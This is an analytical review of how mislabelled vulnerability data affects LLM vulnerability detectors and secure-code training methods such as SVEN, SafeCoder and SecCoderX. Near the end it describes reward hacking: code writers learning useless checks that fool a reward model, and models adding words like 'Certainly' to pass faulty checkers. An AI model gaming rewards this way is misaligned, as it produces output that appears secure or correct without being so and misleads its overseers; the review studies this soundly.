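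On PrimeVul, the models got 7% to 18% of the pairs right. Wrong labels cannot be the main reason for these low scores, because PrimeVul has so few that a perfect detector should be marked wrong on only a small share of the pairs. Scores were also low on a mixed set of 1,000 pairs, half of which contain flaws that someone had reproduced by running the program. The best model got 25% of all 1,000 pairs right, so it solved at most about half of the reproduced ones.

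Scoring the same answers by F1 gave very different results. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models on the mixed set, at 67.2%, but it flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs and got only 11% of the pairs right. A program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower F1 (62.8%) but got more pairs right (18%). Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86) and only weakly with the share of pairs it got right (0.16). Correcting the labels would not remove this weakness of F1.

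Models also get some pairs right by chance. A model that flags each function with probability *p*, regardless of its content, gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and the same share exactly reversed. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the correct ones. They tested 68 models, including 61 smaller open ones, and for 37 of the 68 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

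They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six of the open models, to see whether these contained information about the flaw. The six models' written verdicts were close to guessing, but across a wider group of 67 models, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of similar length. However, repairs usually add code, and in pairs where the repair removed code, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 55%. It had apparently learned to recognise added checks rather than vulnerabilities. A detector trained on mined pairs could do the same even if every label were correct.

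False alarms are a problem for frontier models too. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, found that six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrongly flagged 10% to 50% of secure functions. If 3% of functions are vulnerable and a model finds all of them but also flags 10% of the secure ones, fewer than a quarter of its alarms are right. Some alarms counted as false may be real flaws that nobody has reported, but such flaws would have to be very common to explain rates this high.

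Memorised test data does not seem to explain the models' difficulties either. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examined how five frontier models reasoned about functions from SVEN and PrimeVul, then about vulnerabilities collected after the models' training. The rate of reasoning errors did not differ significantly between the two sets.

Missing context is a more plausible cause, because all of these tests give the model only a single function. Zhang and Chen's agent, which could run the whole program, confirmed 92% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels. The agent used a newer model, and its task was easier in that it was told which commit had fixed each flaw. Still, a low score on isolated functions is weak evidence about what a frontier model can find with the full code and tools to test it.

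## What do wrong labels do to a model that learns to write secure code?

A code-writing model trained on wrong labels may write the wrong code, because the labels determine which version of a function it learns to imitate and which it learns to avoid. Few experiments measure the harm, but the training formulas show which parts of a program a wrong label affects and how strongly.

### How a pair of functions trains a code writer

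A code-writing model produces a program one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the request and the code so far, and then picks one. Security fine-tuning changes these probabilities so that the model is more likely to continue a program with secure code.

SVEN steers a code model towards secure or vulnerable code without changing the model's weights. He and Vechev train a short sequence of numbers, called a prefix, for each of the two, and each prefix adds only about 0.1% to the model's parameters. CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters, produced secure programs 59.1% of the time on its own, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable one.

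SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, describe, changes the model's weights during instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. Each security example consists of a request, a secure program and a vulnerable program that does the same job. One request asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key, which is used in encryption. The secure program contains this line:

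`key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)`

The vulnerable program has `1024` in place of `2048`, which is shorter than the recommended length. Everything else is the same.

SafeCoder uses the same kind of mask as SVEN, written *m*, which is 1 for a changed token and 0 for any other. It minimises two losses:

*L*_sec = −Σ *m*ₜ log *P*(*o*ₜ), summed over the secure program

*L*_vul = −Σ *m*ₜ log(1 − *P*(*o*ₜ)), summed over the vulnerable program

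*P*(*o*ₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the token at position *t*, given the request and all earlier tokens. Training on the first loss makes `2048` more likely, and training on the second makes `1024` less likely. If each number is a single token and the model starts with a probability of 0.3 for `2048` and 0.6 for `1024`, the losses are 1.20 and 0.92. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.05.

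In the data He and colleagues collected, an average program has 367 tokens, and only about 9% of them lie within the changes. The security losses apply only to these changed tokens. To preserve the model's other skills, SafeCoder mixes the security examples with a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers. SVEN instead uses a third loss to keep the model's predictions in unchanged code close to those of the original model.

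Both methods treat every changed token as relevant to security and the later version as the safe one.

### What three kinds of error do to the losses

A refactoring mislabeled as a security fix trains the model on a preference unrelated to security. In the yara commit described earlier, a developer replaced a call to `IS_WORD_CHAR` with a call to `_yr_re_is_word_char`. If this edit enters the training data, SafeCoder's losses make the new name more likely and the old one less likely, although neither is safer. The new name is specific to yara, so a model that used it in another project would call a function that does not exist there. The effect is probably strongest in code that resembles yara, because each probability depends on the preceding text. Elsewhere, the main problem may be that the example teaches the model nothing about security.

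A "secure" program that is still vulnerable can do more direct harm. Suppose a developer lengthens an RSA key from 512 to 1024 bits. The recipe labels the new version secure, and *L*_sec makes `1024` more likely, even though SafeCoder's example treats that value as the flaw. If the remaining flaw is instead in code the developer did not change, its tokens have a mask of 0, so neither loss acts on them. Without masks, the model would learn to imitate the entire "secure" program, including its flaw.

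A fix that only adds code gives *L*_vul no tokens to penalise. In the `load_name` example from the section on duplicates, the fix inserts a length check before the copying instruction. Every token of the vulnerable version also appears in the repaired one, so all its masks are 0 and *L*_vul is 0. The model still learns from the pair through *L*_sec. If *L*_sec raises the probability of starting the check from 0.1 to 0.8, the combined probability of the alternatives at that point, including copying the data immediately, falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

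The type of repair therefore affects how much the model can learn from a correct pair. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) sorts fixes into those that swap a dangerous function for a safe one, those that add a check and those that remove the dangerous code. A swap contributes to both losses, but a fix that only adds code contributes nothing to *L*_vul, and one that only removes code contributes nothing to *L*_sec. Real fixes do not always fit one type, and the paper's human and automatic labels disagreed mostly on pairs that combine a swap with an added check.

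A single commit can also produce several wrong labels. In the zstd commit, three of the four changed functions gained only debug messages. Under SafeCoder's losses, training on the before-and-after pairs from these three functions would raise the probability of debug messages and penalise nothing. Only the fourth pair would train the model to check for remaining space.

### The penalty is largest for ordinary code

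The two losses respond to the model's confidence in opposite ways:

| Probability the model gives the token | Cost in the "secure" program, −log *p* | Cost in the "vulnerable" program, −log(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

On a correct pair, the designers want this, because a flaw that the model would write with 90% confidence is more urgent than one it would rarely write and should get a larger penalty. But models are usually most confident about common code. If curation misses a bad pair and a harmless, common token ends up on the "vulnerable" side, the loss on that token is 2.30 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.105 at 0.1.

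The loss is 22 times as high for the common token as for the rare one, but the difference in their effect on the model is smaller. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The size of this loss's gradient with respect to a token's raw score equals the token's probability, *p*, so the gradient is nine times as large for the common token as for the rare one.

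SVEN's penalty behaves differently because it compares the two prefixes with each other. For a token in a vulnerable program, the loss is

−log [ *P*_vul ÷ (*P*_vul + *P*_sec) ]

where *P*_vul and *P*_sec are the token's probabilities under the vulnerable and secure prefixes. If the two prefixes begin with similar probabilities, the fraction is about one half and the loss is about 0.69, however common the token is. A mislabelled pair still teaches the secure prefix to avoid harmless code, but the initial cost is no higher for common tokens. The extra weight on ordinary code is thus a property of SafeCoder's loss, and other training methods need not share it.

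Even correct pairs can involve tokens that are harmless in most programs. *DeepGuard* (2026), which presents another training method for secure code, gives an example involving command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a system command. The trained model becomes less likely to write the `f` that begins a Python f-string, which inserts values into text. Building a command this way is dangerous if a stranger supplies the values, but programmers often use f-strings safely. In this example, the model's probabilities changed little overall, so the method did not suppress common code across the board. A wrong label would teach the model to avoid such a token even where it is safe.

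### 803 checked pairs against 15,207 unchecked ones

He and Vechev ran the most direct test of how label quality affects a model that writes code. They trained SVEN once on its 803 hand-checked pairs of functions and once, without any review, on all 15,207 pairs changed in the commits of its three source datasets. The larger set includes the 803 checked pairs, and training on it took about 19 times as long.

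The model trained on the 803 reviewed pairs did better than the one trained on the larger set on both security and functional correctness (whether the programs do what was requested). He and Vechev conclude that for this task data quality matters more than quantity. The larger set contained every good example in the smaller one, so the other 14,404 pairs must have made training worse under these conditions.

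Wrong labels are one likely reason, but the two sets also differ in other ways:

- **Types of weakness.** The reviewed pairs cover nine CWE categories, partly because He and Vechev could test those categories automatically. The unreviewed set also contains fixes for other weaknesses, which may be correct but have little bearing on the test.
- **Usefulness outside the project.** The review removed some correct fixes because they work only in one project, such as the tcpdump check described earlier.
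- **Amount of training.** Both versions used the same settings, although one had 19 times as much data. Settings that suit 803 pairs may push a model too far from its original behaviour when it trains for 19 times as long.
- **Programming language.** Almost half of the programs in the reviewed set are in Python, including 408 examples of SQL injection. BigVul and CrossVul consist mostly of C and C++, so the unreviewed set probably has a smaller share of Python.

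The drop in functional correctness suggests that at least one of these differences mattered. Both programs in a pair may work even if their security labels are wrong. Longer training or a large amount of project-specific code could therefore explain the drop more easily than wrong labels could, although irrelevant edits could also contribute.

A fairer comparison would have used 803 unreviewed pairs with the same mix of weaknesses and languages. The main experiments also used old models, versions of CodeGen with 350 million to 6.1 billion parameters. A more capable model might ignore irrelevant edits better, or it might learn them more thoroughly.

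SafeCoder later added the reviewed pairs to its own data, and *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) used them for both training and evaluation. If the 94% label accuracy that Ding and colleagues measured holds for the whole set, about 48 of the 803 pairs are mislabeled, and any project that uses all of them has those errors in its data.

### Labels checked by a static analyser

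Manual review limited SVEN to a small number of pairs. For SafeCoder, He and colleagues replaced most of that review with CodeQL, a static analyser. They kept a commit if CodeQL reported a certain type of weakness before the change and none of that type afterward. Running CodeQL on every commit would have taken too much computation, so they first searched commit messages for keywords and rejected commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, since large commits usually contain unrelated work.

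| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits | More than 145 million |
| After the filter on keywords and size | About 150,000 commits |
| CodeQL could analyse the code | About 25,000 |
| CodeQL reported the weakness before the commit but not after | 1,211 |
| After rebalancing and cleaning | 465 examples |

Only about one commit in 300,000 led to a final example. After the first filter, the largest loss occurred when CodeQL could not analyse most of the projects, typically because it could not find their dependencies. In the final stage, He and colleagues reduced the number of examples of two overrepresented weaknesses, removed a few examples that CodeQL had probably judged wrongly and added ten of their own. The final dataset covers 23 CWE categories and six languages, compared with nine categories and two languages in SVEN.

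This check catches commits that match a keyword but repair nothing, such as the renamed licence directory in VUDENC. It is weaker against tangled commits, because CodeQL examines the whole project and, once a commit passes, the pipeline labels every function the commit changed. The 40-line limit makes unrelated edits less common but does not exclude them. A commit may also pass the check if it rewrites the code so that CodeQL no longer recognises the flaw, even though the flaw is still there.

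SafeCoder's combined training set has 1,268 examples, 465 of its own and 803 from SVEN. He and colleagues tested six models in 60 programming scenarios, using CodeQL to judge the output. With ordinary instruction tuning, 59% to 70% of the programs were secure. With SafeCoder it was 89% to 93%. (Later sections discuss how far such scores can be trusted.) They then removed one part of the method at a time from two of the models. HumanEval is a test of whether generated programs work:

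| Version | StarCoder-1B, secure | StarCoder-1B, HumanEval | Phi-2, secure | Phi-2, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Without the 465 new examples | 74.1% | 19.2% | 69.2% | 44.6% |
| Without masks | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| Without the penalty on vulnerable code | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |

The version without masks helps show the effect of irrelevant code, because it uses the same programs and labels as the full method and differs only in that its losses treat every token as relevant to security. Removing the masks lowered security by 12 percentage points on StarCoder-1B and 11 on Phi-2. A tangled commit causes a similar but smaller problem by adding irrelevant tokens to those that the mask selects.

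Both models' functional correctness rose slightly on HumanEval, which is surprising because the loss heavily penalises ordinary code. Without masks, each token before the first change appears in both programs with the same text in front of it. If the model gives that token probability *p*, its total loss is −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.5, so training should make the model less certain even about tokens it had right. The ordinary examples in the training mix probably offset this effect, so penalising common code may do less harm in practice than the formula suggests, at least when most of the training consists of ordinary tasks.

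Removing the 465 new examples caused the largest loss of security, but it is a poor test of label accuracy because it also narrowed the training data. The remaining 803 pairs were the ones that people had checked by hand, but they covered fewer weaknesses, and 42 of the 60 test scenarios were designed to match the weaknesses and languages in the new data. He and colleagues confirm that the model trained without the new examples did badly on the categories it had not seen.

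Coverage of weakness types matters because SafeCoder transfers poorly to CWE categories missing from its training data. On scenarios from such categories, its effect on four models ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10, and two changed by about a point or less. SVEN transferred somewhat better. It raised CodeGen's security from 53.4% to 77.1% on four unseen categories, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another 13. Strict label checking could therefore leave gaps if it removed all examples of a weakness, even if the remaining labels were perfect.

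The small number of examples also makes individual errors more serious. SafeCoder repeats examples from rare combinations of weakness and language until each combination has at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. He and colleagues found that this repetition improves security and makes the results more consistent between runs. But only one of the 465 examples covers CWE-732 (incorrect file permissions) in C or C++. If that example is in the training split, the model sees it 20 or 40 times in each pass through the data, and if its label were wrong, the model would have no correct example of that combination to outweigh it.

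### No measured relationship between noise and security

We know of no experiment that has varied the share of wrong training pairs for a code-writing model while keeping the number of pairs, the weaknesses and the training settings the same. Such an experiment would start with accurate pairs, replace a growing share of them with refactorings or failed repairs, and measure how secure the resulting code is. Without one, nobody can say, for example, how much security a model loses when 20% of its training pairs are wrong.

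Reversing every label would swap the roles of SVEN's two prefixes, so the "secure" prefix would learn from vulnerable code and CodeGen's security would be about 37% instead of 92%. The 37% figure is approximate because the two kinds of program use different masks. Real errors are seldom complete reversals. Most of those found in audits involve irrelevant edits, which should pull the model towards its original 59% more than towards 37%. How security changes between these points as label errors increase is unknown.

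The closest experiment tested whether a model could recognise commits that fix vulnerabilities, which is a different task from writing secure code. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) trained a large model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on four combinations of data and used the same test for each. When the model had to keep false alarms very low, training examples linked to CVE records helped more than a larger amount of data. This agrees with SVEN's result, but the experiment compared sources of data and did not directly vary the share of wrong labels.

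The same study offers some evidence that a capable model can learn to be right in some cases where its labels are wrong. In a random sample of commits labelled as unrelated to security, 7.6% had the wrong label. The rate was higher among 200 of the model's apparent mistakes, so some of those predictions were correct. A model that writes code might resist noise similarly, but its task is harder in one respect. A patch detector can ignore an irrelevant edit, whereas SafeCoder's losses directly adjust the probability of each token in that edit.

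### Flawed "secure" code in a purpose-built dataset

Errors in "secure" examples also occur in datasets that weren't built by mining. SecureCode is a public collection of conversations in which a developer asks for code and the answer shows a vulnerable version, explains the danger and then gives a secure one. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed* describes the maintainers' audit of the collection.

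The maintainers reviewed their examples and removed 25 of the 1,412 about web security and 3 of the 750 about AI systems. The combined rate of 1.3% is far below the error rates in BigVul or Devign. However, the maintainers produced this figure themselves and counted only defects they confirmed, so it is probably a lower limit.

Of the 25 web examples, 14 were mislabelled. In most of these, the developer asked about storing passwords but the answer dealt with a different vulnerability. Another four fixed something other than the stated flaw. In the remaining seven, the "secure" code still had the flaw. One called a function that turns off a web framework's protection against malicious scripts. Another had an authorisation check that failed because the program evaluated its conditions in the wrong order.

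The three AI examples contained protections that did not work. One was supposed to find passwords and other secrets in training data by measuring how random each piece of text looked. The code computed this measure but always returned 0.0, so it never removed anything. Such errors are easy to miss because the code looks like a complete defence. A model that imitates it could learn to write convincing protections that have no effect.

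Most of the other problems were in the supporting information. The maintainers removed 802 wrong CVE references and replaced 21 with the right ones. They also found that 613 of the AI examples had descriptions of "real" incidents with invented details, such as exact financial losses. These descriptions were in a separate field and the lessons did not depend on them, so they should do little harm to a model trained only on the conversations. The wrong CVE references would matter more to a researcher who used them to split the data by date or to remove duplicates.

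Before the audit, near-duplicates of training examples made up 11.6% of the test set. The maintainers grouped examples whose opening requests had a Jaccard similarity above 0.75 and kept each group on one side of the split. By that threshold, no near-duplicates of training examples remained in the test set.

The maintainers then retrained the eight existing SecureCode models and added two new ones. The account includes no security scores from before and after, so it is unclear whether removing the 28 examples changed the code the models write. Comparing scores alone would not have settled this, because the collection had also grown from 2,185 to 2,372 examples and the maintainers had switched to a different fine-tuning setup.

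### Fixes written by a language model

Some researchers now keep the vulnerable function from a mined dataset but replace the developers' repair with one written by a language model. This avoids the unrelated edits in the original commit. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) built PrimeVul+ this way in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. They selected 3,289 functions from PrimeVul, covering 14 CWE categories, and had DeepSeek-R1 repair each one over several rounds of self-criticism. They checked the repairs with CodeQL, and human reviewers examined a sample.

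DeepSeek-R1 also wrote several requests for each function, meant to resemble how developers ask for code. Some describe a feature in a way that invites an unsafe solution. Others give the model the harmless beginning of a program to continue. The dataset has 2,500 tasks, divided into finding flaws, repairing them and writing secure code. Quan and colleagues used the finding and repair tasks for ordinary fine-tuning and reserved the writing tasks for reinforcement learning.

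They compared fine-tuning on PrimeVul+ with SafeCoder on three models of about 7 billion parameters. The CWEval columns count only programs that are both correct and secure. The other two measure security alone:

| Model | Training | CWEval, C/C++ | CWEval, Python | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None added | 28.9% | 45.0% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | SafeCoder | 19.2% | 43.5% | 87.2% | 70.8% |
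| Qwen2.5-Coder | PrimeVul+ | 32.7% | 47.8% | 86.0% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | None added | 25.0% | 32.0% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | SafeCoder | 23.1% | 24.0% | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | PrimeVul+ | 30.8% | 34.9% | 82.5% | 62.9% |
| CodeLlama | None added | 13.5% | 21.7% | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| CodeLlama | SafeCoder | 8.4% | 11.8% | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| CodeLlama | PrimeVul+ | 26.9% | 30.4% | 83.0% | 73.8% |

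SafeCoder raised both security-only scores for every model but lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure. PrimeVul+ improved all four scores. The comparison is less exact for CodeLlama because the SafeCoder row uses a different version of the model. On the security-only tests, SafeCoder still scored slightly higher than PrimeVul+ for Qwen2.5-Coder, and it scored much higher for DeepSeek-Coder on CyberSecEval.

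The advantage of PrimeVul+ can't be attributed to cleaner pairs alone, because its training also included finding and repairing flaws and used more varied requests. To isolate the effect of the new repairs, Quan and colleagues would have had to train on the same functions and requests with the developers' original fixes.

Rewriting the fix also does not correct wrong "vulnerable" labels. If the selected functions have the same error rates as Ding and colleagues' samples of PrimeVul, about 260 to 460 of the 3,289 were not vulnerable in the way their labels imply. A language model told to repair such a function will probably change something anyway. CodeQL may then report no flaw in the new version only because the old one had none, and training on the pair would teach a model to make an unnecessary edit.

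Other methods, including Secure-Instruct and localized preference optimization, use a language model to generate both the vulnerable and secure versions, so they do not depend on commit history. This makes it easier to cover rare weaknesses and to keep the two versions alike except for the flaw. But the accuracy of the labels depends on how reliably the model generates secure and vulnerable code, and on the tool that checks its output. If the model generates a faulty repair and the tool does not detect the flaw, the repair enters the dataset labelled as secure. Because the same model generates all the examples, similar mistakes can recur across many of them.

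## What happens when a noisy label becomes a reward?

In some newer methods, developers train a detector on mined labels, then use it as the reward model for a second model that writes code. The second model isn't trained on the labels directly, so a wrong label can harm it only by changing the detector's scores. But a detector that has learned a mistake can repeat it on thousands of new programs.

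### How SecCoderX turns labels into rewards

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, describe a system called SecCoderX, which works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and R2Vul, imagines projects that might need similar code, and writes coding tasks that are likely to lead a programmer into a given weakness. This produces about 24,000 tasks, each tied to one CWE category.
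2. GPT-4.1, the teacher, writes an explanation for each of 37,000 labelled samples. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learns to reproduce the explanations and the verdicts.
3. The smaller model then practises on R2Vul, earning 1 point when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The result is the reward model.
4. The writer attempts each task ten times. The reward model judges every attempt, knowing which weakness the task was meant to provoke.

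Steps 3 and 4 use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the others at the same task. An attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Wrong labels probably do little harm in step 1. Gemini receives the CWE category as an instruction, so it can write a task that invites that weakness even if the original function never had it. Steps 2 and 3, however, depend directly on the labels.

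### Is the label noise low?

Wu and colleagues chose PrimeVul, CrossVul and R2Vul partly for their "low label noise". This fairly describes PrimeVul, where Ding and colleagues found 86% to 92% of the "vulnerable" labels correct. It also fits R2Vul, at least by its creators' account. In *R2Vul*, Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score each changed function from 0 (unrelated to the vulnerability) to 4 (directly responsible) and kept only those that scored 4. Three team members checked 100 of the kept functions, and at least two of the three confirmed 93 of them.

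Chen and colleagues judged only 47.8% of CrossVul's labels correct, although their sample was small. The SecCoderX paper lists PrimeVul and DiverseVul as the sources of the teacher's explanations in its main text, but PrimeVul and CrossVul in its appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the explained samples cover nine programming languages and DiverseVul has only C and C++. DiverseVul would have been somewhat better, with 60% to 65% of its labels judged correct in the two manual audits.

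PrimeVul already includes the CrossVul and DiverseVul functions that passed its stricter rules. Adding either dataset in full brings back the functions those rules excluded.

The teacher, GPT-4.1, is unlikely to catch these errors. Its prompt includes the label and the CWE category, with an instruction not to use them, and then prescribes the final answer. If the label is wrong, GPT-4.1 has to write reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict. Weyssow and colleagues deliberately give a teacher model the opposite of the recorded label, collect the plausible but misleading reasoning it writes, and train their detector to avoid such reasoning. In SecCoderX, the same kind of reasoning would enter the training data as a good example.

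Step 3 rewards only the verdict, so it doesn't check the reasoning either. In one case that Wu and colleagues present as a success, the reward model correctly classifies a TensorFlow function as vulnerable to an out-of-bounds write. Its explanation attributes the flaw to the function writing to a table before checking the batch number, but in the printed code the check comes first. A likelier flaw is that the code doesn't reject negative batch numbers.

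### What a "secure" verdict is worth

The reward for a program has four parts:

*r* = *r*_format + *r*_vul + *r*_length + *r*_vul × *r*_length × (1 + *s*)

*r*_vul is 2 if the reward model judges the program secure and 0 otherwise. *r*_format is 1 for correctly formatted output. The other terms compare the program with the one the writer produced for the same task before training. *r*_length is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits. *s* measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1. For correctly formatted programs, the totals are:

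| Length compared with the original | Total if judged vulnerable | Total if judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| Within the normal range | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| 30% to 50% shorter | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Outside both ranges | −1 | −7 to −3 |

Without the penalty in the last row, the writer could earn the security reward by writing nothing, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities.

For programs of normal length, the reward favours security only if the reward model passes secure code more often than vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues report precision and recall on four test sets, and the pass rates can be calculated from these. PrimeVul's test set has 870 functions, and the published recall figures fit an even split of 435 vulnerable and 435 secure. A recall of 80.69% means that the model flagged 351 of the vulnerable functions and passed 84. A precision of 50.29% means that those 351 were about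 half of the 698 functions it flagged, so it also flagged 347 secure functions and passed only 88.

The pass rates are thus 20.2% for secure code and 19.3% for vulnerable code. Multiplying the difference by the 2 points for a "secure" verdict gives an expected reward gap of about 0.02. The same calculation for the other test sets gives:

| Test set | Secure code that passes | Vulnerable code that passes | Reward gap | Reward gap before step 3 |
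|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 20.2% | 19.3% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| ProSec | 31.7% | 10.8% | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| SVEN | 39.0% | 16.0% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| R2Vul | 74.0% | 29.0% | 0.90 | 0.62 |

(The class sizes are inferred from the published scores. ProSec and SVEN also fit an even split, and R2Vul fits 906 vulnerable and 932 secure functions.)

With the interaction term, a "secure" verdict is worth 4 to 6 points for a program of normal length. This raises the gap to between 0.04 and 0.06 on PrimeVul and between 1.8 and 2.7 on R2Vul, but the ratio between them stays the same. On PrimeVul, the difference in pass rates is well within what chance could produce with 435 functions on each side.

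The last column suggests a problem with how Wu and colleagues measured progress. Step 3 raised F1 on all four test sets but narrowed the reward gap on all but R2Vul, the dataset used for that step. On PrimeVul, F1 rose from 56.3% to 62.0% because the model flagged more code, both vulnerable and safe. F1 can hide this, as Cichoń and Dmitruk found with frontier models, and it is a poor guide to whether a detector will make a good reward model.

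### Is label noise to blame?

The weak result on PrimeVul has other plausible causes, though PrimeVul has too few wrong labels for errors in the test set to explain it. The equal class sizes suggest that the test pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version. Frontier models also struggled to tell such pairs apart without the surrounding program. GPT-4.1, which Wu and colleagues did not train on these labels, would have a gap of only 0.22 on the same functions.

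R2Vul is an easier test because its secure examples include functions unrelated to any fix. This may also explain why step 3 hurt performance elsewhere. R2Vul's labels are fairly clean, but a model can score well by recognising the kind of function that tends to have flaws, without learning what a repair changes.

The reward model's task is also narrower than general detection, because the model is given the weakness to look for. This hint raises its average F1 from 64.0% to 67.9%. In step 4 the hint is usually relevant, because Gemini designed each task around that weakness. The programs in step 4 also come from a language model, so PrimeVul's difficult real-world functions may be a poor guide to the reward gap there. ProSec's synthetic examples are probably a better guide, and the gap on them is 0.42.

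The code-writing models improved after training. Wu and colleagues measured this with the effective safety rate, which is the average score over all tasks when insecure programs score 0 and secure programs score from 0 to 1 for how well they work. The rate rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These are gains of 2 to 3.5 percentage points, or 10% to 12% in relative terms. Two other training methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered the rate for all three models.

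The reward model evidently contributed to the gain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote secure programs 47.6% of the time before training and 54.0% after it, but only 48.1% when Wu and colleagues trained it without the security reward. Most of this effect appeared on CyberSecEval, one of the two benchmarks. The percentages on the other, CWEval, fit a set of 119 tasks, which would mean 40 secure programs before training, 43 after training without the security reward and 46 after training with it.

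One example suggests that the trained writer may partly have learned to avoid code with a bad reputation. The original program measures a string, allocates exactly enough memory for it and copies it with `strcpy`, a function notorious for overflows. The new program copies a fixed number of bytes instead. Wu and colleagues call the original vulnerable, but it can overflow only if something lengthens the string between the measurement and the copy.

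These results show that an imperfect reward model can still be useful. Wu and colleagues did not train a second reward model on corrected data, so their results don't show how much more the code model would have improved with cleaner labels.

### Averaging over errors and optimising against them

In supervised training, the examples are fixed, so a labeling error that affects 1% of the data still affects 1% at the end of training, and correct examples of the same kind can outweigh it. In reinforcement learning, the code model generates its own examples. If it generates a kind of program that the reward model wrongly rates as secure, training makes that kind more common, so the same error occurs more often.

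Random errors do not have this effect, because the writer cannot learn to trigger them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case for GRPO. They define *J* as the pass rate of good answers minus that of bad ones, which is half of the basic reward gap in SecCoderX. If *p* is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J* ÷ σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

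where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is above zero, bad answers die out. At zero nothing is learned, and below zero bad answers take over. Under this model even PrimeVul's *J* of 0.009 would be enough eventually, but with half of the answers bad, learning would be about 40 times slower than with R2Vul's 0.45.

A systematic error can change *J* during training. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 programs:

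| Kind of program | Number | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 500 | 74% |
| Insecure | 490 | 28% |
| Insecure, with a useless check that always convinces the reward model | 10 | 100% |

Across all 500 insecure programs, 29% pass, so the reward model looks as good as it did on R2Vul. At first, training mostly replaces ordinary insecure programs with secure ones. But programs with the useless check get a higher average reward than secure ones. Once the ordinary insecure programs are gone, *J* is 0.74 − 1, or −0.26, and training favours the useless check over real security. This happens only if the writer produces the check often enough and training lasts long enough.

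In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks with faulty checkers. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy in the "python" experiment ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the result.

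Systematic errors in a reward do not always lead to collapse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models with two sets of tests as the reward. One had about three tests per task and the other about 105, and the smaller set accepted some wrong programs. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and almost half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. After 400 steps, however, the models trained with the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong had not grown. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find more to exploit. A reward model might also be easier to exploit than a set of tests if the same misleading feature works across many tasks.

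Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. SecCoderX's reward model is between 50% and 73% accurate on its four test sets, yet the code-writing models trained with it improved. Most of the surveyed studies concern mathematics, and accuracy thresholds from one field evidently do not carry over to another.

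### Rewards for individual tokens

SecCoderX gives one reward to a whole program, although a flaw may depend on a few tokens. SRCode, which Quan and colleagues developed alongside PrimeVul+, adds rewards for individual tokens. A large teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, reads each program and lists the tokens that belong to secure code, such as a bounds check. Each listed token gets a reward of 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it also sets a penalty of at most 0.2, which SRCode divides evenly among all tokens. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because vulnerabilities often come from missing code rather than from a particular token.

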